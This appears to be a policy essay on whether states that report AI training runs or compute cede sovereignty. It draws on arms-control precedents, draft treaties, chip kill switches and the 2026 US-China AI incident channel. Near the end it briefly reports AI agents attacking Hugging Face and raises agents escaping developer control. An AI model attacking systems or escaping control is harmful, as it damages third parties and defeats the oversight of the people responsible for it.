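India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of missile tests without such disputes over status. In October 2005 they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile flight tests at least three days before the start of a five-day launch period. Neither may launch from within 40 kilometres of their border or the line that divides Kashmir, or aim within 75 kilometres of either. The notices pass between the foreign ministries and diplomatic missions. The agreement survived the attacks on Mumbai in 2008 and the air strikes of 2019. It does not cover cruise missiles, a serious gap that became clear in March 2022, when India accidentally fired one into Pakistan.

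India and Pakistan are both outside the NPT, and neither is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so neither had a higher status to lose by dealing with the other. Their agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests also gave them no reason to discuss that status, because it covers the missiles and does not classify the states testing them. Resolution 1172 had called on both countries to stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It was not an enforceable ban like the one North Korea faces, but other governments could have complained that the two were making arrangements to test weapons they had been told to give up. In practice, most outsiders preferred notified tests to unannounced ones.

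### Names, bans and audiences

| Exchange | Label at issue | Is the activity forbidden? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| American deliveries to Taiwan in the UN Register | Importing "state" | No | The public, in a UN document |
| North Korean satellite notices | None, since the sender uses the ordinary form of warning | Yes, by the Security Council | All shipping |
| Nuclear talks between China and India | Nuclear-weapon state | The Security Council called on India to stop its programme | Officials, though the talks would be public knowledge |
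| Missile-test notices between India and Pakistan | None | The Security Council called on both to stop developing nuclear-capable missiles | The other government, with public warnings to ships and aircraft |

How a report classified a party disrupted these exchanges more than a ban on the reported activity did. North Korea has sent notices of satellite launches that the Security Council forbids, while China stayed out of the UN Register of Conventional Arms for nine years over American entries for deliveries to Taiwan that broke no UN ban. In the two exchanges that continued, the sender had to state only where and when something would fall. The American entry listed Taiwan among states, and nuclear talks might seem to place India among the nuclear powers, so in both cases a government that cared who belonged to the group objected.

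Publicity matters mainly because of who gains from it. North Korea wants an audience for its satellite notices. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January but do not publish them, so neither can use them to impress anyone. China would not accept the American entries appearing under the UN's name, in a table of transfers between states. Publicity alone cannot have been the problem, because China returned to the Register knowing that Washington planned to publish the same deliveries separately.

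The Register's experts could instead have renamed the column "recipient" and kept Taiwan in it. That would have preserved the information and answered an objection to the word "state". It probably would not have satisfied Beijing, since Li had argued that Taiwan did not belong in the Register at all.

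## Would reporting training runs or compute mean accepting outside authority?

China left the UN arms register because an American report listed Taiwan among importing states. A government that resists AI reporting on grounds of authority makes the more basic objection that no outsider is entitled to the information. International lawyers usually reply that a state exercises its sovereignty by agreeing to report and loses none of it.

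That reply goes back to the case of the British steamship Wimbledon, which reached the Kiel Canal in March 1921 with 4,200 tons of munitions for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The German authorities refused to let it through. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of every nation at peace with Germany, but Germany argued that letting arms pass would breach its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Germany in August 1923. The Court accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but held that the power to make treaties is itself an attribute of sovereignty. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a study of the judgment, describes this reasoning as a way round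 the "sovereignty dilemma", the tension between international rule-making and state sovereignty.

In his dissent, the German judge Schücking (1923) argued that a treaty right over a foreign state's territory should limit that state's sovereignty as little as possible. The majority accepted this narrow reading where a clause is doubtful, but not where its words are plain. On that approach, a state's promise to give notice of a training run does not give the other state a right to read the code or visit the data centre unless the treaty's text grants it.

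The Court's reasoning works best for a state that signs freely, can leave, and knows what it has promised. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war, and the Court held it to the treaty anyway. The law has since changed, and under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Economic pressure does not void a treaty. The conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. So a state that joins a reporting scheme to keep its access to AI chips has validly consented, even if its public calls the decision a surrender.

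The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closer to unlawful coercion. As a last resort, it would let its parties use cyberattacks and military strikes to stop any state, including non-signatories, from developing superintelligence. It would presume that any unauthorised development that breaks its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence. A government that signed to avoid an air strike could argue that its consent was void. Rebutting that argument would depend on other states accepting a training run as grounds for pre-emptive self-defence, which is far from certain.

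Consent also means less when a state cannot take it back. States can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty with a year's. The draft also asks for a year's notice, but in that time the departing state must give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. In practice, it could escape supervision of its AI industry only by losing most of that industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

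A state that signs an agreement can also be bound by rules that have not been written yet. States have accepted this under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten the agreed cuts for every party, including those that voted against. But every party to the protocol has a vote. Under the draft, a council that begins with only the United States and China could amend the whole agreement. Other parties could make recommendations, but the council would not have to adopt them. The head of the technical body could also lower a reporting threshold immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. A state that had agreed to report runs above 10²² FLOP might then have to report runs above 10²¹, although it had agreed only to the procedure for changing the threshold.

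### From incident notices to locks on chips

Reporting proposals differ mainly in what the recipient may do with the report. Under the most modest, the recipient can only read it and ask questions. The most far-reaching put controls inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys these controls from an engineer's point of view. One proposal it covers, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, would combine a chip registry, licences, and caps that stop a chip after a set amount of computation.

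| Design | Real proposal | Who receives the report | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | The US-China procedures proposed by IAPS | The other government | Ask questions and warn its own network operators |
| Voluntary notice of training runs | An early stage in the roadmap of Scher and colleagues | The other government | Read the notice, with no right to delay the run |
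| Mutual declarations of data centres | The same stage of the roadmap | The other government | Compare the declaration with satellite images and other intelligence |
| Mandatory reports to an international body | The chip register of Scher and colleagues | A technical body, which passes everything to Washington and Beijing | Inspect the sites and require a state to move its chips to fewer of them |
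| Prior approval with inspection | The training rules of Scher and colleagues | The technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors on site | Refuse the run, demand changes or pause it |
| Control built into chips | The Global Compute Pause Button | The authority that runs the registry and the licences | Stop or slow the chips |

A state that notifies a rival of incidents concedes almost no authority, because it decides what to send and the rival cannot act on its territory. A government would more likely hold back out of embarrassment than concern about authority, since it would be admitting that something had gone wrong.

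The next two designs in the table come from an appendix in which Scher and colleagues sketch how Washington and Beijing might build up to a full agreement. They call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it. In its second stage, each government would notify the other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Each would also send the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of its data centres. The report would describe the systems' purpose, capabilities and hardware but leave out model weights and algorithms. Neither side could forbid what the other announced, as with the missile-launch notices of 1988.

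Listing large data centres concedes little, even if it sounds more intrusive than giving notice of a single run, because a rival can already see them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because it uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. To check a declaration of sites that small, a rival would need the host's electricity records or permission to go inside. The lower the two governments set the threshold for declarations, the more access they will have to grant each other to verify them.

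Thresholds for training runs create similar pressure, because developers can split a run into pieces. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. To detect this, a verifier has to track chips as well as declared runs. Because notice alone is easy to evade, an official has reason to suspect that a request for it will grow into a request for a chip register, even if the rival asks in good faith.

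### The draft agreement in detail

The draft by Scher and colleagues would first require every party to list, within 120 days, all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The list would give the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. Each party would have to update it at least every 90 days and keep those clusters in declared facilities that inspectors could enter. Before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, a party would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

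American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. They could read the data at the site but not take storage devices away, and either country's inspectors could demand changes before signing. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

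For further training of existing models, the draft's ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The draft calls a state's submission a report, but it functions as an application for a permit.

This is a great deal of authority, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, could leak sensitive information and would burden industry. They argue that it is justified because nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so any country that built one would endanger all the others. Readers who share that view will think the loss of autonomy small beside the danger. No change to the reporting rules would settle their disagreement with readers who see two governments licensing the world's computing for a speculative reason.

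### What the vetoes do

The technical body would answer to the US-Chinese Executive Council, whose two members would act only by consensus and could each veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, none with a veto.

The vetoes remove much of the reason for Washington and Beijing to fear world government, because no majority could outvote either of them. Without the consent of both, the council could not amend the agreement, choose the head of the technical body, keep a lower threshold in force beyond thirty days, or order what the draft calls a challenge inspection, a visit to a site where someone suspects cheating. Each country could therefore block challenge inspections on its own territory, which protects its sovereignty but weakens verification. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent on-site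 inspectors and each country's own intelligence work.

Requiring approval for training runs does mean accepting outside authority, because neither country could start a run until both agreed. This holds even though both would have consented to the arrangement and it would be reciprocal. Under the draft, a Chinese inspector could stop an American run of 10²³ FLOP by declining to sign, without having to give a reason, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Under the Stockholm Document, a state could not refuse inspectors, but the inspectors could not cancel the military exercise they had come to see. The draft would therefore give each country a power over its rival's industry that neither alliance in Cold War Europe had over the other's army.

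Every other party would have the duties without the protection. Suppose a French company wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. France would report the run to an international body, American and Chinese officials would read the code in the French data centre, and either country could refuse to allow the run. The technical body would also have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received, unfiltered. If France thought the refusal unfair, it could complain to the council, but the United States and China, which had sent the inspectors, would decide the outcome there.

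Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly as AI changes, and they leave open which other countries might negotiate a seat. Their reasoning about the two powers is plausible, since neither would submit to a vote of 190 states, but it gives France, India or Brazil less reason to accept the council. The NPT also divides its parties into two classes, but it lets all of them vote on amendments, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

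### Checking a report without reading everything

Part of the objection to inspectors concerns what they would learn. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to check a declaration without exposing the code and data behind it. They do not draft an agreement or create a council. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle show on its own whether a state was complying:

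- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- taps on the network between chips, made from devices that both sides have vetted
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The layers require very different amounts of consent. A state can spy on a rival without permission, but a network tap requires the rival to install a foreign-approved device in its data centres. The analysis could stay confidential, though, so the verifier would learn little beyond whether the declared work matched the actual work. Baker and colleagues also consider only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues covers clusters as small as 17 chips. An agreement built on the taps and sensors would therefore affect fewer companies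 and reveal less about each.

This approach would ease the worry about spying, which also drove much of the Soviet army's resistance to inspection. The question of authority would remain, since a state would still have to submit to the check. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a violation. Either rule would pressure a state to answer, even if the answer revealed little.

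The methods that reveal less are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve several technical problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. Governments that wanted a verified agreement soon would therefore have to rely on human inspectors, who offend national pride more than a sealed device would.

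Most proposals include reporting, and fewer include permits. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how much compute people use. Only four would have an authority approve training in advance, and four include some form of kill switch. The review assesses technical feasibility rather than sovereignty, but it notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a scheme before technical ones do. The record so far supports this. Ansari judges that governments could carry out physical inspections today, but the US and China have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres.

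### Control built into chips

Writers on AI raise the sovereignty objection most directly against controls built into chips. In one design, a chip can perform a set amount of computation, then stops until it receives a new licence signed with a cryptographic key that only the licensing authority holds. In a RAND variant that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal speed.

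A state that dislikes a reporting duty can refuse to report, then argue its case and bear the consequences. If its chips need a licence to run, it has no such chance to refuse, because the authority can shut down the data centre just by withholding a signature. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects with the consent of member states and, as Ansari points out, cannot switch off a reactor from Vienna.

Ansari argues that such controls would give the few states that produce advanced chips, chiefly the United States, power over basic infrastructure, and that importing countries would resist. Petrie and colleagues, engineers who design these systems and whom Ansari cites, think fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty. China has already objected to the possibility of such controls. In July 2025, its internet regulator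 summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that it did.

The usual remedy is to share the keys among several governments, but its effect depends on whether the keys are needed to license chips or to shut them down. If ten governments hold keys and every licence needs all ten signatures, any one of them can shut down the other nine by refusing to sign. If a shutdown needs all ten signatures, any one government can protect its own chips, so the scheme cannot be used against a key holder that cheats. Both versions appear in the proposals that Ansari surveys. Baker and colleagues advise that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, which fits the second version. Under a majority rule, no single government could force or block a shutdown, but a government with few allies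 could still have its chips shut down by the others.

None of these controls is close to deployment. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. Governments that fear a kill switch therefore have time to object to one, and that fear is no reason to refuse a telephone call about an incident.

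### Laws that already reach foreign developers

Some governments already claim authority over foreign AI developers without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act requires any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its offices, to notify the European Commission when the model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must do so within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs long in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends.

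A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers requests from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the Office. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk, and the threshold for presuming this is 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below that threshold.

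The Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. It cannot stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, and a laboratory that keeps its model out of Europe has no obligations to it. Its authority over foreign developers therefore rests on a kind of consent, given by the company rather than its government. That government may still object. For example, China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars firms from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and Beijing might interpret that to cover detailed answers to the Commission.

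The United States tried to reach foreign developers through their suppliers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and about very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making those reports quarterly. The order also directed the department to write a rule about foreigners who trained models on rented American computers. Its January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report, usually within 15 days, any foreigner who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to collect the same information.

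The company that rented out the chips would have made the report, so a Chinese laboratory could have ended up in an American government file even if neither the laboratory nor Beijing had reported anything. Such reporting avoids the question of recognition. But it doesn't require the foreign government's consent, on which the Wimbledon argument depends, so that government has more reason to call it an intrusion than it would a treaty it had signed.

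President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed either rule. He left in place his own January 2021 order, which had first called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Ansari says the Biden order showed that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but the evidence for that is thin because the rule for cloud companies never took effect. Ansari's observation that the European and American systems both relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them, is better supported.

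### Two training runs under each design

The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (word fragments). The factor is 6 because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 86 times less. An H100 chip working at half its rated speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. To finish in 90 days, the large run would need about 9,400 of these chips and the small one about 110.

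| Rule | 300 billion parameters, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 billion parameters, 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Nothing, unless something goes wrong | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |
| Voluntary notice, if the two states chose a line of 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the other government before the run | Nothing |
| Mutual declarations of data centres | The site's location and capacity | Nothing, unless the states declared very small sites |
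| Chip register of Scher and colleagues | An entry for the cluster | An entry for the cluster |
| Training rules of Scher and colleagues | A ban | A full report, then American and Chinese approval |
| EU AI Act, if the developer sells in Europe | Notice to the Commission, and a representative if the developer is foreign | No notice, but a representative if the developer is foreign and the model is not open-source |
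| US order of 2023, since revoked | Nothing, as the run is below 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing, unless the data were mainly biological sequences |
| Chip caps set at 10²⁵ FLOP for a whole run | The chips stop on about day 25 | The run finishes |

According to the thresholds collected in *How to Catch a GPU*, Al Ramiah and colleagues would also forbid the large run, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would allow it with a licence. A government that agreed in principle to "report large training runs" would not yet know whether it had to give notice of the run, apply for a licence or abandon it.

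For the small run, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval of the training itself. *A Narrow Path* would also require a licence for clusters faster than 10¹⁷ operations a second, a threshold that 110 H100 chips just exceed. If the developer used the same 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP to improve an existing model instead of training a new one, the Scher draft would forbid the work outright, because its limit for further training is 10²³ FLOP.

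Without any report, a rival could also find out more about the large run than the small one. The large run's 9,400 chips would need a site close to the size that satellites can reliably find, so a declaration would mostly confirm what the rival's analysts could work out. The small run's 110 chips would fit into about one shipping container, and a rival would be very unlikely to find them from outside. A rule that covers runs of that size can work only if states let inspectors in or trust each other's police to find the chips.

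## How have the United States and China handled the objection in their AI talks?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This is a much smaller commitment than reporting training runs to each other or licensing them, neither of which they have publicly agreed to do. Each government announced the channel in its own text and used its own name for the technology. Their defence ministries had by then worked under similarly loose terms for twelve years.

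### Military notice between the two countries

In the autumn of 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Notification is voluntary, and the first annexes were narrower than the memorandum's title. One annex covers major announcements of security policy, such as defence white papers, which governments publish anyway. Another covers observing each other's exercises, and a third, added in 2015, covers using a defence telephone line in a crisis. American officials wanted a further annex on ballistic missile launches, but the two sides did not agree on one.

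China signed a launch-notification agreement with Russia in 2009, so it does not object in principle to warning a foreign power about its missiles. It has been more guarded with the United States. Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side, because a state with a large arsenal can publish its numbers and deter its rivals, while a state with a small one relies on its enemy not knowing how many missiles it has or where they are. But Russia's arsenal is also far larger than China's, so this argument cannot fully explain why China treats the two countries differently. China probably minds exposure less when it does not expect to fight the country that receives the information.

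China also questions whether the activity being made safer is legitimate. American officials have said that their Chinese counterparts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver. Beijing wants American ships and reconnaissance aircraft to stay away from its coast, and agreeing to rules for avoiding accidents there seems to imply accepting that they will keep coming.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over the open Pacific since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and welcomed this as a step in the right direction. Japan's government said China had not told it about the missile, although the Japanese coast guard had received a warning of falling space debris. No agreement required China to warn Washington, so China could choose whom to tell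 and how much to say. Despite the notice, New Zealand called the test unwelcome and concerning.

Beijing also treats contact as something it can withdraw. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China could suspend an AI channel for similar reasons, even if nobody objected to the channel itself.

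### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the September 2026 talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue. In its account of the Geneva meeting, the United States expressed concern about the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and called the United Nations the main channel for governing the technology. Neither government announced any arrangement for notifying the other.

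That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed on the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point in nearly the same words, but they have since used different names for their AI dialogue.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times. After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

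Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could reveal something about how each country evaluates its models, but it would not require a laboratory to announce that it was training one.

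Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. The account included no rules for the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the two sides also promised an action plan for their overall relationship, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

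American officials then described further understandings without publishing a text. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

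Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope uncertain. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower category. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments at least included it in their accounts. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

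### What the channel requires

Bessent proposed a notification system in September, but the published texts promise only a "communication channel". Under a notification system, a government is expected to send a notice when a certain kind of event occurs, whereas a channel lets it decide whether to send one. A government could therefore stay silent about an incident without breaking any promise in the published texts. Neither text mentions training runs, data centres or compute.

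The Greek technology publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted after the summit that the channel had no starting date and that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also asked whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

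The dispute over copying AI models shows why the definition of an incident matters. Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, and Beijing calls the accusation groundless. If copying counted as an incident, an American notice would be an accusation, and a Chinese reply might look like a confession. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control is an easier case. Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The sender of such a notice would have a strong reason to send it, because silence could look like guilt.

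Companies will often learn about an incident before their government does. OpenAI's agents, for example, carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was missing from the plan. If developers are not required to tell their own government quickly, an official on the telephone may have nothing to report. The United States and China could each impose that duty on their own companies.

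Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that the arrangement requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He suggested named contacts, a scale for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. These measures would answer most of the open questions without requiring either government to judge the other's political system or its right to develop AI. It is less certain that anyone would answer in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

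### Two names for the same dialogue

Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Three days later, the White House used the term in its summit fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant passages. Xinhua published China's official list of outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

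| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its standing | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
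| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft and changed the names. Each government names its own country first, which is normal in diplomacy. The claim that both leaders had agreed on the American term is more unusual, because it attributes to Xi a choice of words that his own government did not announce.

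When reporters asked about the difference in terms, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson continued to say "AI". Trump had written that Xi seemed to like the new name, "super intelligence", but Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

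These two governments have long used separate texts. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, issued before Washington recognised the People's Republic, each side stated its views on disputed matters in its own paragraphs. The method works because each government is responsible only for its own words. If Beijing had signed a joint text on "super intelligence", other states might have inferred that the United States could name the technology for everyone, while a joint text on "AI" would have meant Trump dropping his own term within days of announcing it.

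Using two names does little practical harm as long as they mean the same thing. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people, and a channel covering only those systems would not require anyone to report an ordinary AI-enabled break-in. The Trump administration uses its term for AI in general, so the two texts probably have the same scope. But the definition of "incident" would have to be identical in both versions, because officials working from different lists cannot classify an event together.

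Washington moved closer to Beijing's language elsewhere in the summit documents. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The September fact sheet added "respect", matching the Chinese text. When Chinese officials speak of respect between states, they often include respect for China's political system and its claim to Taiwan. The Obama administration at first repeated Xi's phrase about a new model of relations between major countries, which included mutual respect, but later dropped it, partly because it seemed to endorse those claims. In his November speech, Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" instead, though one speech does not establish a change of policy. A critic looking for a concession on legitimacy would find stronger evidence in the word "respect" than in the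 incident channel.

### What "No. 1 and No. 2" concedes

Bessent, quoted in War on the Rocks, described the United States and China as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", which places China behind the United States but ahead of everyone else. He used this ranking to argue for the openness expected in any cross-border activity. By the same reasoning, any country that rose to second place would have a claim to similar talks, whatever Washington thought of its government.

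Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If China caught up, Washington might find the same talks harder to defend at home, although the danger from incidents would be at least as great.

Bessent conceded more in November, when he said that the dialogue would show how "two nations" could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". Unlike a ranking of capability, that phrase suggests that both countries have some responsibility for everyone else. Asia Times found Chinese commentators claiming that Washington had sought the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. On that reading, the state that asks for notice lowers its own standing. Both governments could therefore tell their publics that the talks confirmed their strength, which probably made agreement easier.

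### Resistance to outside authority

Trump told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed care. The next day he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if Trump, like his science and technology chief Kratsios, objects to international bodies but not to limits negotiated directly with Beijing.

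It is unclear whether Trump wants any limits on AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the September summit he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China shared this position. After the summit he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An incident channel fits those remarks because it restrains nobody, but a duty to report large training runs would be harder to square with them, since developers and officials would suspect that a limit was coming.

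China accepts international governance more readily, provided it runs through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on a new institution to govern AI. The initiative also calls on countries that supply AI to others to respect the recipients' sovereignty and laws, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which Beijing hoped to base in Shanghai. China's concern about authority therefore depends heavily on who exercises it, and Beijing would view a body that it helped to design, and in which developing countries had seats, quite differently from a set of American rules.

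The initiative also says that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. That principle gives Beijing an official basis for resisting proposals to slow development. A limit on both countries could preserve the American lead, and China would lose more if it expected to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that Beijing sees Washington as trying to widen the gap. Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI are consistent with opposing a slowdown, because a government can insist on controlling AI without agreeing to build it more slowly.

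The Chinese texts on the 2026 talks do not repeat the military argument that transparency favours the stronger side, though it would easily apply to AI. China has less access to advanced chips, and regular reports on its training runs could show Washington which export controls were working. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. If China had just reported where its companies trained their models, its officials might reasonably have regretted doing so.

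### Critics at home

Besides doubting Beijing's good faith, American critics have accused Washington of making concessions to get meetings. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, called the Biden administration's renewed contacts in 2023 "zombie engagement" and argued that officials were holding back tough measures to keep the talks going. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the contacts by arguing that intense competition requires intense diplomacy.

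Events in November 2026 gave both arguments some support. CNA cited American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips, and quoted him saying that nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there". This was close to what Gallagher had warned about. But the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access in the same week, and the meeting went ahead. The talks may have affected the timing and severity of American measures, but they did not stop them. Bessent replied to sceptics that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, and that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

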